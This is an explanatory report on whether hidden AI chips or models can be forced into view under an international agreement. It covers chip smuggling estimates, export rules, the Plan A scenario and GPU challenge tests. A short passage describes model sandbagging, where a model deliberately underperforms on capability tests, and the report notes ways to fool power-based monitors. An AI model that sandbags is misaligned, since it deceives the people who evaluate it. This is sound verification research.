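# Can hidden AI compute or capability be forced into the open?

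## What does it mean to force a hidden stockpile into view?

If governments agreed to limit the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), each would have to worry that another was hiding something. A state could open its known data centres to inspectors while running a prohibited project on computer chips it had never reported, or it could keep a powerful AI model secret from everyone outside a small team. These undeclared chips and models make up a hidden stockpile. The usual approach is to search for it with satellites, electricity records, spies and informants. Forced exposure instead uses a test, threat or incentive meant to make the holder use, show or move what it has not declared, and so reveal it.

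The leading powers have no agreement that a hidden stockpile would break, and so far such agreements exist only as researchers' proposals. The United States and China decided in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither step includes verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor this, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

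### Compute, training and running

Compute is computing power, which in AI comes mostly from specialised chips. Operators install these chips by the thousand in data centres and connect them so that they can work on one problem. Researchers measure quantities of different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance.

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output is good. This occupies many chips for a long time. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 54 days on 16,384 H100s, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) notes that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions, roughly one every three hours. Running the finished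 model, called inference, needs relatively few chips, since the weights no longer change and the chips only compute an answer to each question. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) emphasizes this point because it means that small clusters can do forbidden work. A company that serves millions of users needs many chips because it runs many copies of the model at once, but a small group using a dangerous model for its own purposes does not.

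The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives the standard reasons for an agreement to limit compute, even though people worry about the models themselves. Advanced models need compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are big enough to notice. Inspectors can count chips and suppliers can refuse to sell them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, so a scheme to track them would need the consent of only a few parties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made much the same case earlier, and warned that restricting access to trained models is far harder than restricting access to hardware.

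Treaty texts express the limit as a number, usually of floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that a chip performs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of the eight prohibit training above a set threshold, and these thresholds range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so a thousand of them at peak speed would reach the lowest limit in about 12 days and the highest in about 32 years. Real training runs reach only part of the peak speed and would take longer. Whether a thousand hidden chips amount to a serious breach therefore depends on the treaty, and also on the date, since better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

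### Chips and models hide differently

Chips are physical objects, finite in number, and they draw a lot of power in use. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with servers and networking included. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. A new generation comes out every 12 to 18 months, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a three-year-old chip needs about four times as much electricity as a new one for the same work. A hidden stockpile therefore falls behind newer chips whether or not its owner uses it. An agreement that also stopped the production of better chips would remove much of this relative loss, and with it one reason for the owner to use the stockpile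 soon.

A model's weights are files that someone can copy to a drive and leave in a drawer for years without drawing any power, and an inspector who seizes one copy can't tell from it how many others exist. Partly for this reason, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led from the research institute RAND, bases its scheme on accounting for compute. Stored data and algorithms take up very little space, and searching for them would have to be far more intrusive than accounting for compute.

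A known model can also have hidden abilities. It may score poorly on tests because it deliberately underperforms or because the people presenting it make it do so, which is known as sandbagging. As Baker and colleagues point out, even good tests don't help if testers don't know a model exists.

A hidden model does nothing until somebody runs it on hardware, but this gives a verifier only limited help. Baker and colleagues expect that a small deployment in a declared data centre could fall within the measurement error of the power meters there, so the owner of a secret model may not need secret chips.

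### Declared and undeclared compute

Baker and colleagues describe verification as a dealing between a prover, the party whose conduct is under scrutiny, and a verifier, the party that scrutinises it. The prover reports which large clusters it owns and what it does with them. The verifier then has to establish that the reports are accurate and that they are complete, and each half splits in two:

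- Subgoal 1.A: the declared work really took place as the prover described it.
- Subgoal 1.B: that work complies with the rules, for example because the model passed the required safety tests.
- Subgoal 2.A: the declared clusters did no large-scale work besides what the prover reported.
- Subgoal 2.B: the prover has no undeclared clusters, either in concealed parts of a known data centre or on separate sites.

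"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so the scheme leaves smaller uses alone by design.

The fourth item is of a different character from the rest. For 1.A to 2.A the verifier knows where the chips are and can attach instruments to them or send people to look. For 2.B there may be no address. This matters because a rational cheat picks the easiest route, so that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance at the weakest subgoal. If a regime caught 99% of cheating on declared chips and 20% of hidden clusters, it would catch about 20% of competent cheats. (Baker and colleagues add that someone might combine small violations of several kinds, which the rule of thumb ignores.)

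Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which should in principle cover all four subgoals on its own. One uses security features inside the AI chips, which could log what a chip computes or refuse to run unapproved work. Two more use separate devices: network taps that record the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors that measure things like power draw. The last three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. The paper treats satellite images and inspections for undeclared clusters only as supplements, because Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get round them. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attacks. The layers that depend on people could start soon, but their reliability is uncertain.

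Most research has focused on declared compute. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals are better at checking how monitored chips are used than at tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. The recording method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) covers only subgoals 1.A and 2.A. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. The scheme they sketch uses special hardware inside data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential checks, but a state can install such hardware only in a data centre it knows about.

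### Waiting for a signal, or provoking one

In passive detection, the verifier observes while the prover does whatever it was going to do anyway. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) gives an example. Kimpson clipped a current sensor to a chip's power supply, recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference, and trained a detector to recognize permitted work. The detector caught all 188 episodes in which hidden training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. However, Kimpson reports that an operator can defeat the detector without triggering an alarm by slipping training into the reference recording.

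Most of what gives away a hidden data centre (heat, cooling plant, a steady electrical load) comes from running chips, so even perfect monitoring of these signs would miss a warehouse of chips that are switched off. Forced exposure tries to deal with this by giving the holder a reason to act.

Whether the holder will act depends on what the secret is worth. The forum essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell's model of a covert adversary, who cheats only if he expects to stay unseen. Let V be the value of the secret stockpile to its holder, p the probability that it comes to light, and C the harm to the holder if it does. The holder keeps the secret as long as V > p × C. Better satellites raise p, as does a forced test, which makes the holder do something visible. Pressure on idle chips lowers V. But the verifier doesn't know what values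 the holder assigns to V and C. A government that expects its stockpile to decide a war may set V so high that no realistic penalty outweighs it.

Watching and forcing overlap somewhat, because watching can change where people hide things. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data centre under the sea to escape satellites, and may then have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building them, whose staff can talk. Teague and colleagues add that the state would need a cable-laying ship, and that most of the world's roughly 60 such ships are trackable.

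Forced exposure proper takes four forms.

A **test on declared chips** requires the prover to show that the chips are free for honest work. In a challenge test, the verifier sets a task at short notice, and the chips must finish it within a time limit. They should fail if a covert project is using them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a related scheme that checks past work. Network taps record what a cluster did, and the verifier receives only signed hashes, short codes that identify a record without revealing it. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and the prover must submit the originals for checking in a secure environment.

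**Pressure that makes idle chips costly** is for stockpiles whose location is unknown. Nobody can send a task to chips they cannot find, so the only lever is the owner's interest in not wasting them. The literature on this is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten mention "incentives to surface hidden data centers" in half a sentence without developing the idea, and all the measures they list for detecting hidden capacity are ways of looking or gathering information. Baker and colleagues come closest to a worked-out mechanism, with chips that slow down unless they receive a periodic licence. The owner would have to come forward or see the chips become useless. Making such a licensing lock tamper-proof is an unsolved engineering problem, and the method would not affect chips already hidden without one.

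An **inspection meant to provoke a reaction** uses the demand for entry to try to make hiders reveal themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, six of which include challenge inspections that a verifier can demand at short notice, but they class these as a way to ensure compliance at monitored sites. To inspect an undeclared site, the verifier must first suspect a location. A more ambitious idea is to announce an inspection and watch for reactions elsewhere, such as lorries leaving a compound or a sudden drop in electricity use. The history of arms control is the place to look for evidence on whether hiders give themselves away like this.

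A **test of a model** looks for concealed ability. Testers use whatever prompting or retraining brings out the most the model can do, a process they call elicitation. The test assumes that the prover has handed the model over.

The tests on chips and on models both start from something the prover has already disclosed. Only pressure and provocation reach what it has hidden, which is what matters when a cheat picks the weakest subgoal.

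### Floors and ceilings

A weightlifter can prove that he can lift 100 kg by lifting it, but he cannot prove in the same way that he could not lift more. If he tries 110 kg and the bar stays on the floor, the judges do not know whether he has reached his limit or is pretending.

Completing a challenge test shows that a prover has at least enough working chips to do the task in the time allowed, but it sets no upper limit, because other chips may be running elsewhere. Similarly, solving a hard problem shows that a model has at least that much capability, but a model that fails may be sandbagging. Failure is ambiguous for chips too. A cluster that breaks down every three hours, as Meta's did, will sometimes miss a deadline for innocent reasons, and an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every miss as cheating.

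A lower bound on the computing a chip does for a known task can sometimes give an upper bound on its hidden work, if the verifier knows the chip's total capacity from another source. A declared chip's maximum speed is known from its design, so a task that demands nearly all of it leaves little room for anything else. It is hard to tell how little when the verifier has only a power meter. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the room for hidden work grows with the amount of declared work and with the uncertainty about how much energy that work needs, and it grows further if the hidden work uses little energy.

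A whole country's total has to come from records of how many chips the factories made and where they went, because no test can supply it. Such records are possible because so few firms make the chips, though some chips remain untraced. There is no equivalent count for models. The best substitute is an estimate of the most compute a state could have used, which puts a rough limit on what it could have trained. That limit loosens each time somebody finds a more efficient way to train.

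## How much computing power could be hidden?

Since no test can give a country's total, a verifier would have to find the hidden part by subtraction. It would take all the AI chips that factories have made, remove those that have broken down or gone for scrap, and remove those that inspectors have located:

hidden chips = chips made − chips retired − chips located

Whatever is left over is either hidden or a mistake in the records, and it is tiny compared with the numbers used to calculate it. In a scenario discussed below, the world has 200 million H100-equivalents and one state has hidden 500,000 of them, or 0.25%. If the production records are wrong by 1%, the error is two million, four times the hidden stockpile. A total is therefore of little use on its own. The verifier needs a list of individual chips by serial number, so that it can ask where each one went and look for the ones nobody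 can account for.

### Where each count leaks

Factory records are the easiest to get right, because so few firms make advanced chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how the United States and China could jointly control new supply. They would tell chip designers (such as Nvidia and Huawei) and manufacturers (such as TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC) to supply only licensed customers, and would post inspectors to check. He calls this easy, and it may be for chips made after an agreement begins. For older chips, the verifier would depend on whatever records the companies kept, and SMIC's records are in a country that is itself under scrutiny. Owners could also report working chips as burnt out, so inspectors would have to see the chips reported as dead.

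Sales records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may not be the user. US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which sent most of what it ordered on to China. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, puts the quantity at about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. According to the prosecutors, the front company lacked the capacity to store or use what it was buying, so comparing its orders with its floor space might have exposed it earlier.

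Chips become harder to trace once they leave the seller. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the smuggling route into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port, and passing through a third country. It identifies 11 tactics and argues that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, partly because smugglers can combine them. Exporters rely heavily on their own compliance programmes to prevent smuggling, but Fortune (2026) describes a growing list of cases despite these programmes. Tracing individual shipments finds some of the smuggled chips, but perhaps not many. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia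 to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly half a percent of the value in the Supermicro case.

An audit compares sales records with the equipment on site. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since its founding in 2023, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The audit revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips but could not establish where they had gone, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. Audits can also miss diversion altogether. In another case, a broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, yet Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

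Location checks try to track the chip itself. US officials have hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers, but buyers in China expect this and search for them, according to a Reuters report relayed in BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China*. A sturdier method would use the chip's own electronics. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 km away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. However, if someone extracts the key, a computer in Singapore can answer for a chip in Shenzhen. If a chip never answers, the verifier learns only that it is missing.

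Because of these gaps, Plan A, the proposal that Alexander describes, would gather nearly all existing chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites". New chips would go there straight from the factory, and auditors from the other side could inspect the sites. This would make verification much simpler, because an advanced chip found running anywhere else would be a violation, whatever its history. The dangerous period is before the move, when owners who see the agreement coming can remove chips from their records. At the deadline, verifiers could not tell these chips from ones that had broken or that a bankrupt company had failed to record.

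### What smuggling into China reveals about the records

Chips smuggled into China in breach of US export controls are the best evidence of how inaccurate records can be. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute, a third of China's, and about as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

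Epoch blended two estimates. For the first, it added up cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for smuggling that nobody had noticed. The second estimate is based on sales in China, where reporters had found dozens of dealers selling the chips. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely number of chips each sold in a year (204 to 12,000), then raised the result somewhat to include buyers who avoid dealers. It ran both calculations many times with random values for the uncertain inputs. The median was 530,000 for the estimate from missing chips and 700,000 for the estimate from dealers.

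The estimate from missing chips depends most on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median guess is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. Lowering the share from 80% to 10% makes the estimate eight times larger. Nobody has measured this share for chips, so Epoch drew on figures for tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but the estimate still depends on chip smuggling being similar to these other crimes.

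Other estimates are similar, but they share data and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated around 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch also took its dealer numbers for 2024 and most of its assumptions about their sales from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction. Epoch also averaged the simulated results of its two methods, which, as it notes, narrows the interval.

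No one knows China's total very well either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while Epoch's "a third" implies about 2 million. Some of the difference may be because Epoch leaves out compute that Chinese customers rent abroad. The ChinaTalk analysts are confident of their number only to within an order of magnitude. If China declared 2 million, a verifier could not tell whether the other 800,000 were hidden or had never existed.

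Smuggled chips may not count as hidden for the purposes of an agreement, because selling them is legal inside China, many are probably doing ordinary commercial work, and Beijing could simply declare them. The exporter's records failed to account for something like 3% of the world's compute when the Chinese government had no reason to help. A serious agreement would track chips better because it would open Chinese records and sites to inspection. However, journalists found the dealers in Epoch's data partly through the advertising they needed to attract customers, and a state programme that bought chips for itself would not need to advertise.

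### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

A chip in a known building can also serve an unknown user. A covert project could rent time in a foreign data centre through a subsidiary or a reseller, and a count of chips by location would not reveal this. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on this kind of remote access. The rule aims to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026).

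According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in US export rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting one job among several sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their operator later starts selling restricted access.

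The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement but must file monthly reports, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

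The rule's record-keeping requirement is the part useful to a verifier. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers, including who ultimately owns them, and a data centre's refusal to provide this information is a red flag. A chip count would need similar records. But the records depend on companies questioning their own customers, who may lie. The rule doesn't cover chips that China makes without American technology, and its records are collected for American export enforcement. Both governments would have to agree to share them with a joint inspectorate.

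### How much Plan A expects to escape

The most detailed estimate of how much computing power an agreement would miss is in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes a scenario in which the United States and China jointly slow AI development and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group offers the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

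Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed co-author, reports in Astral Codex Ten that the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. Most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and the governments would find most of the others through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC.

Plan A gives an 80% confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI compute that China could acquire without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. American intelligence might have strong suspicions about a stockpile that still counts as hidden under this definition.

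The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development. On those figures, a covert project could have between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a median estimate of 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects it. In the branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000, a third of the median, so it is not the worst case.

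The amount China could hide depends heavily on whether the missing chips are measured as a share of China's total or the world's. Alexander concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under audit. That would not follow if the missing chips are a share of the world's total, as they are in Plan A's range. On Epoch's figures, China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that were still true when the deal began, 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 15% of China's, leaving about 85% under audit, and even 0.1% would be about 1% of China's.

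The authors acknowledge substantial uncertainty in these numbers. Members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects while working on the scenario, and they write that further work could improve the analysis a great deal. Their best guess is that a covert project has around a 10% chance of reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040 without detection. They put the chance that the deal itself would dissolve or badly degrade by then at about 50%. The 10% estimate also relies on detecting projects after they have started, for instance through the heat and electricity use of their data centres, and critics dispute how much confidence that deserves.

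### What a hidden stockpile could train

The time that a training run takes is the number of operations it needs, divided by the number the chips perform each second:

time = operations needed ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that chips actually achieve, and 40% is plausible for a large run. At that rate, 500,000 H100-equivalents with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would perform 500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above most of the range of treaty limits that researchers have proposed, would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. At 20% utilisation, perhaps because the chips were spread over several small sites with slow connections, it would take 58 days. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, to about 280,000 physical chips at the mix in the Supermicro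 case.

A single run may take only a month, but Alexander reports that the group expects a covert project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A single run only repeats what somebody already knows how to do. To get ahead, a covert project would have to do its own research, which takes many experiments, and the group treats compute as a key driver of research. It estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute each leading lab had before the deal. If research speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 30 years to do one year of a leading lab's work. Nobody knows whether the relationship is proportional. If clever ideas matter more than the number of experiments, the project would move faster and need less time to gain a decisive advantage.

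Better algorithms shorten the run. If the number of operations required falls by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years the same run takes 1/*g*ᵗ of the original time. The table shows a run that needs 5 × 10²⁶ operations with today's algorithms, for several sizes of stockpile at 40% utilisation. The last two columns assume, only for illustration, that the requirement halves every year.

| Stockpile (H100-equivalents) | Today's algorithms | After two years | After four years |
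|---|---|---|---|
| 750 (limit in the US remote-access rule) | 53 years | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| 200,000 (low end of Plan A's range) | 72 days | 18 days | 4.5 days |
| 500,000 (Plan A's cheating branch) | 29 days | 7 days | 43 hours |
| 1.5 million (Plan A's median) | 10 days | 58 hours | 14 hours |
| 2.8 million (high end of Plan A's range) | 5 days | 31 hours | 8 hours |

This problem shapes Plan A, which lets the legal stock of chips grow but tries to hold back algorithms. A covert project can copy a better algorithm once it is public, but it cannot copy chips. As the legal stock grows, a fixed hidden stockpile also becomes a smaller share of the total each year, although it can still train whatever it could train before.

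Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether this would work. One argued that researchers who are free to communicate will probably find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A should restrict the spread of such knowledge. Plan A instead requires research to be transparent to the public. Another reader replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, which would make a breakthrough by a small group unlikely. He gave no source for the figure, and even if it is right, his argument applies only to a covert project that works alone. A project that reads the large labs' published research gets their discoveries without running their experiments. Kokotajlo's team defends openness on other grounds, mainly that the public needs to be able to judge the risks.

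A third commenter, who works for the organisation Lightcone, prefers to rely mainly on limiting compute, which would also slow algorithmic progress. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. The hidden stockpile would matter more under his version, because 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be 2.5% of a legal stock of 20 million, ten times their share in Plan A.

The number of chips that a verifier can safely miss falls over time. If the number needed for a given run halved every year, an illustrative rate, the 29-day run that needs 500,000 H100-equivalents today would need about 15,600 after five years and about 490 after ten. That is fewer than the 750 that a Chinese company can now rent from a foreign data centre without triggering the new American licence requirement.

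## Can a test show that declared chips are doing other work?

A covert project may run on chips that inspectors visit every week. If a state diverts a tenth of a declared data centre to prohibited work, factory records and location checks won't reveal it, because the chips are where they should be. To detect the diversion, the verifier has to find out what the chips are doing.

A challenge test works because one task uses up speed and memory that a chip would need for others. Suppose the verifier sets a task that would keep every chip in a data centre busy for exactly one hour. If the owner keeps 10% of the chips on covert work, the other 90% need 1/0.9 = 1.11 hours, so the answer arrives nearly seven minutes late. With only 1% diverted, the delay is 36 seconds.

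A single job spread across a whole cluster is a poor test because one broken machine can hold up the rest. At the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, an hour-long job on 16,384 chips would be interrupted about 28% of the time. Giving each chip its own task avoids this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates from the same Meta data that hardware fails about once per 50,000 chip-hours. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, about four would fail during the hour, while an owner who had diverted a tenth of the chips would be 20,000 short.

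### Four tasks for a chip

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built and timed four such tasks. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) They assume that the verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer around it. Owners can reset or forge a chip's usage counters, and researchers have repeatedly broken secure enclaves, the protected areas of a processor that might otherwise keep a reliable log. The verifier can therefore check only whether the answer is correct and how long it took. Each task begins with a fresh random number from the verifier, so the owner can't prepare answers in advance. Over many rounds, the verifier compares the response times with a limit, allowing for the usual network delay.

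The proof-of-work task is a trial-and-error search, like the one that secures Bitcoin. It uses a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The verifier sends the random number and a target, and the chip tries inputs until one gives a hash below the target. The chip returns that input, which the verifier can check by computing a single hash. Monfared and colleagues chose a hash function that needs a lot of memory for each attempt, so that ordinary processors and specialised hashing machines have little advantage.

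The search time varies by chance. If the chip makes *R* attempts per second and each succeeds with probability *p*, search times follow an exponential distribution whose average and standard deviation are both 1/(*Rp*). Times for 1,000 puzzles on an Nvidia T4, a small data-centre chip from 2018, followed this distribution. Running a language model on the chip at the same time made the searches take longer, and a 9 GB model slowed them more than a 2 GB one.

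Because luck affects the results, a verifier needs many puzzles to detect a modest diversion. Monfared and colleagues recommend at least 20. If the verifier sets the limit so that an honest chip fails 5% of the time, their formula implies that 20 puzzles would have only about a 13% chance of exposing a chip with a tenth of its capacity diverted. A 95% chance would take about 1,000 puzzles.

The sequential delay task removes most of the luck. The chip squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a very large number *N*, and repeats this with the result for a set number of steps, about a million in some of the experiments. Each step in this chain needs the result of the previous one, so extra chips can't speed it up. Anyone who knows the factors of *N* can take a shortcut, so the prover must not learn them. The chip returns the final number and a short proof, which the verifier can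 check without repeating the steps. With 256 chains running in parallel on a T4, the times varied little and rose almost in proportion to the number of steps. Running a language model on the same chip changed them measurably.

But squaring large numbers uses a chip's general-purpose cores, while AI runs mostly on its tensor cores, which are circuits designed to multiply matrices (large tables of numbers). Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up more than 90% of a language model's arithmetic. A test that leaves the tensor cores mostly free therefore gives less information about whether the chip is doing prohibited training.

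The matrix-multiplication task fills this gap. The chip generates two large matrices from the random number, multiplies them and hashes the result, repeating this with new pairs until a hash is below a target. In the experiments on an H100, each matrix had 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication took about 70 trillion operations, which requires at least 0.07 seconds at the chip's peak speed.

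The verifier can check a multiplication without repeating it. If the chip returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, the verifier picks a random column of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares *C* × *r* with *A* × (*B* × *r*). A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. The experiments used five rounds, which reduce that chance to about 3% and take roughly a two-thousandth of the work of repeating the multiplication. Chips round long sums slightly differently, so the comparison must allow for small rounding errors or use whole-number arithmetic.

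Solving times for the matrix task also followed the exponential curve, and larger language models slowed the chip more. Monfared and colleagues describe a fixed sequence of multiplications without the lottery. Its duration should barely vary, so an 11% delay would be much easier to notice, but their reported contention experiments use the lottery version.

The memory-residency test measures available memory instead of speed. The verifier has the owner fill most of the chip's fast memory with random data, 60 GB in the experiments on an H100, which usually has 80 GB. At a random moment within the next two minutes, the verifier sends a new number. The chip must combine this number with data from unpredictable places in its memory and return a hash. If the owner has moved the data into the computer's main memory to make room for something else, the data has to travel back over a slower connection.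 Across 550 measurements, this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too big to share the chip with the data, so answers came noticeably late.

In a ten-minute trial, the memory test barely affected the chip's power use or the speed of a language model running on it. The tasks that require continuous computing used noticeably more power, and the proof-of-work and delay tasks slowed the model. But the memory test occupied three-quarters of the chip's usual memory, so an honest owner could run only models that fit in the remaining quarter. Every test that works by filling a chip has a similar problem, because it leaves no more room for legitimate work than for covert work. A verifier could run a full-capacity test for five minutes a day, which would take up about 0.35% of the chip's time, but a pass would be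 evidence only about those five minutes.

Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as indicators of use and do not claim that the tests would withstand an owner trying to defeat them. They set no formal thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed violations. They tested individual chips, and the other model on the chip was running openly. Their experiments show that a verifier can measure competition for a chip's resources, but it isn't clear how well this would work on a cluster of 100,000 chips belonging to a hostile government.

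### Wiping the memory

Covert work that runs between tests has to store its results, and a partly trained model takes up a lot of space. A memory wipe destroys anything a machine has stored. To prove that the old contents are gone, the owner fills the machine's whole memory with data the verifier specifies, and the verifier then requests the contents of random locations. If the machine can supply all of them, it has no room for anything else.

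*Memory Wipes* describes first experiments by Amodo Design, an engineering firm working on AI verification. Sending the data for a wipe over a network would be slow. A rack (a cabinet of 72 chips in Nvidia's GB200 system) would need about 500 TB, which takes two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. The engineers instead had the machine generate the data from a short seed. To check that it had stored the data and was not recomputing each piece on request, they made each entry depend on many earlier ones and set a deadline of one millisecond for each answer. The processor they tested could compute about 40,900 hashes in that time, while recomputing any entry would take at least 65,536.

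With this protection, filling 130 GiB of memory with 4.4 billion entries would take 9.1 trillion hashes, about 2,000 per entry, and the processor would need 61 hours. Dividing the memory into smaller blocks, each just complex enough that recomputation would miss the deadline, made this much faster. Amodo Design estimates that filling a GB200 tray (one of the shelves of chips in a rack), excluding its disks, would take 43 minutes.

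Disks take much longer to wipe. The engineers filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB per second, but it slowed down after about 12 GiB, averaged 160 MiB per second and took about an hour and 35 minutes. They estimated from this that 15 TB would take about 24 hours. One reader took the results to mean that wiping a rack takes about 24 hours and leaves over 100 TB unwiped. But the engineers scaled up the 24 hours from one drive rather than measuring a rack, and the estimate assumes that the other drives are just as slow and are written one after another. The 100 TB figure is hard to reconcile with the write-up, which expects to leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, unless the figure counts disks that a quick wipe would skip.

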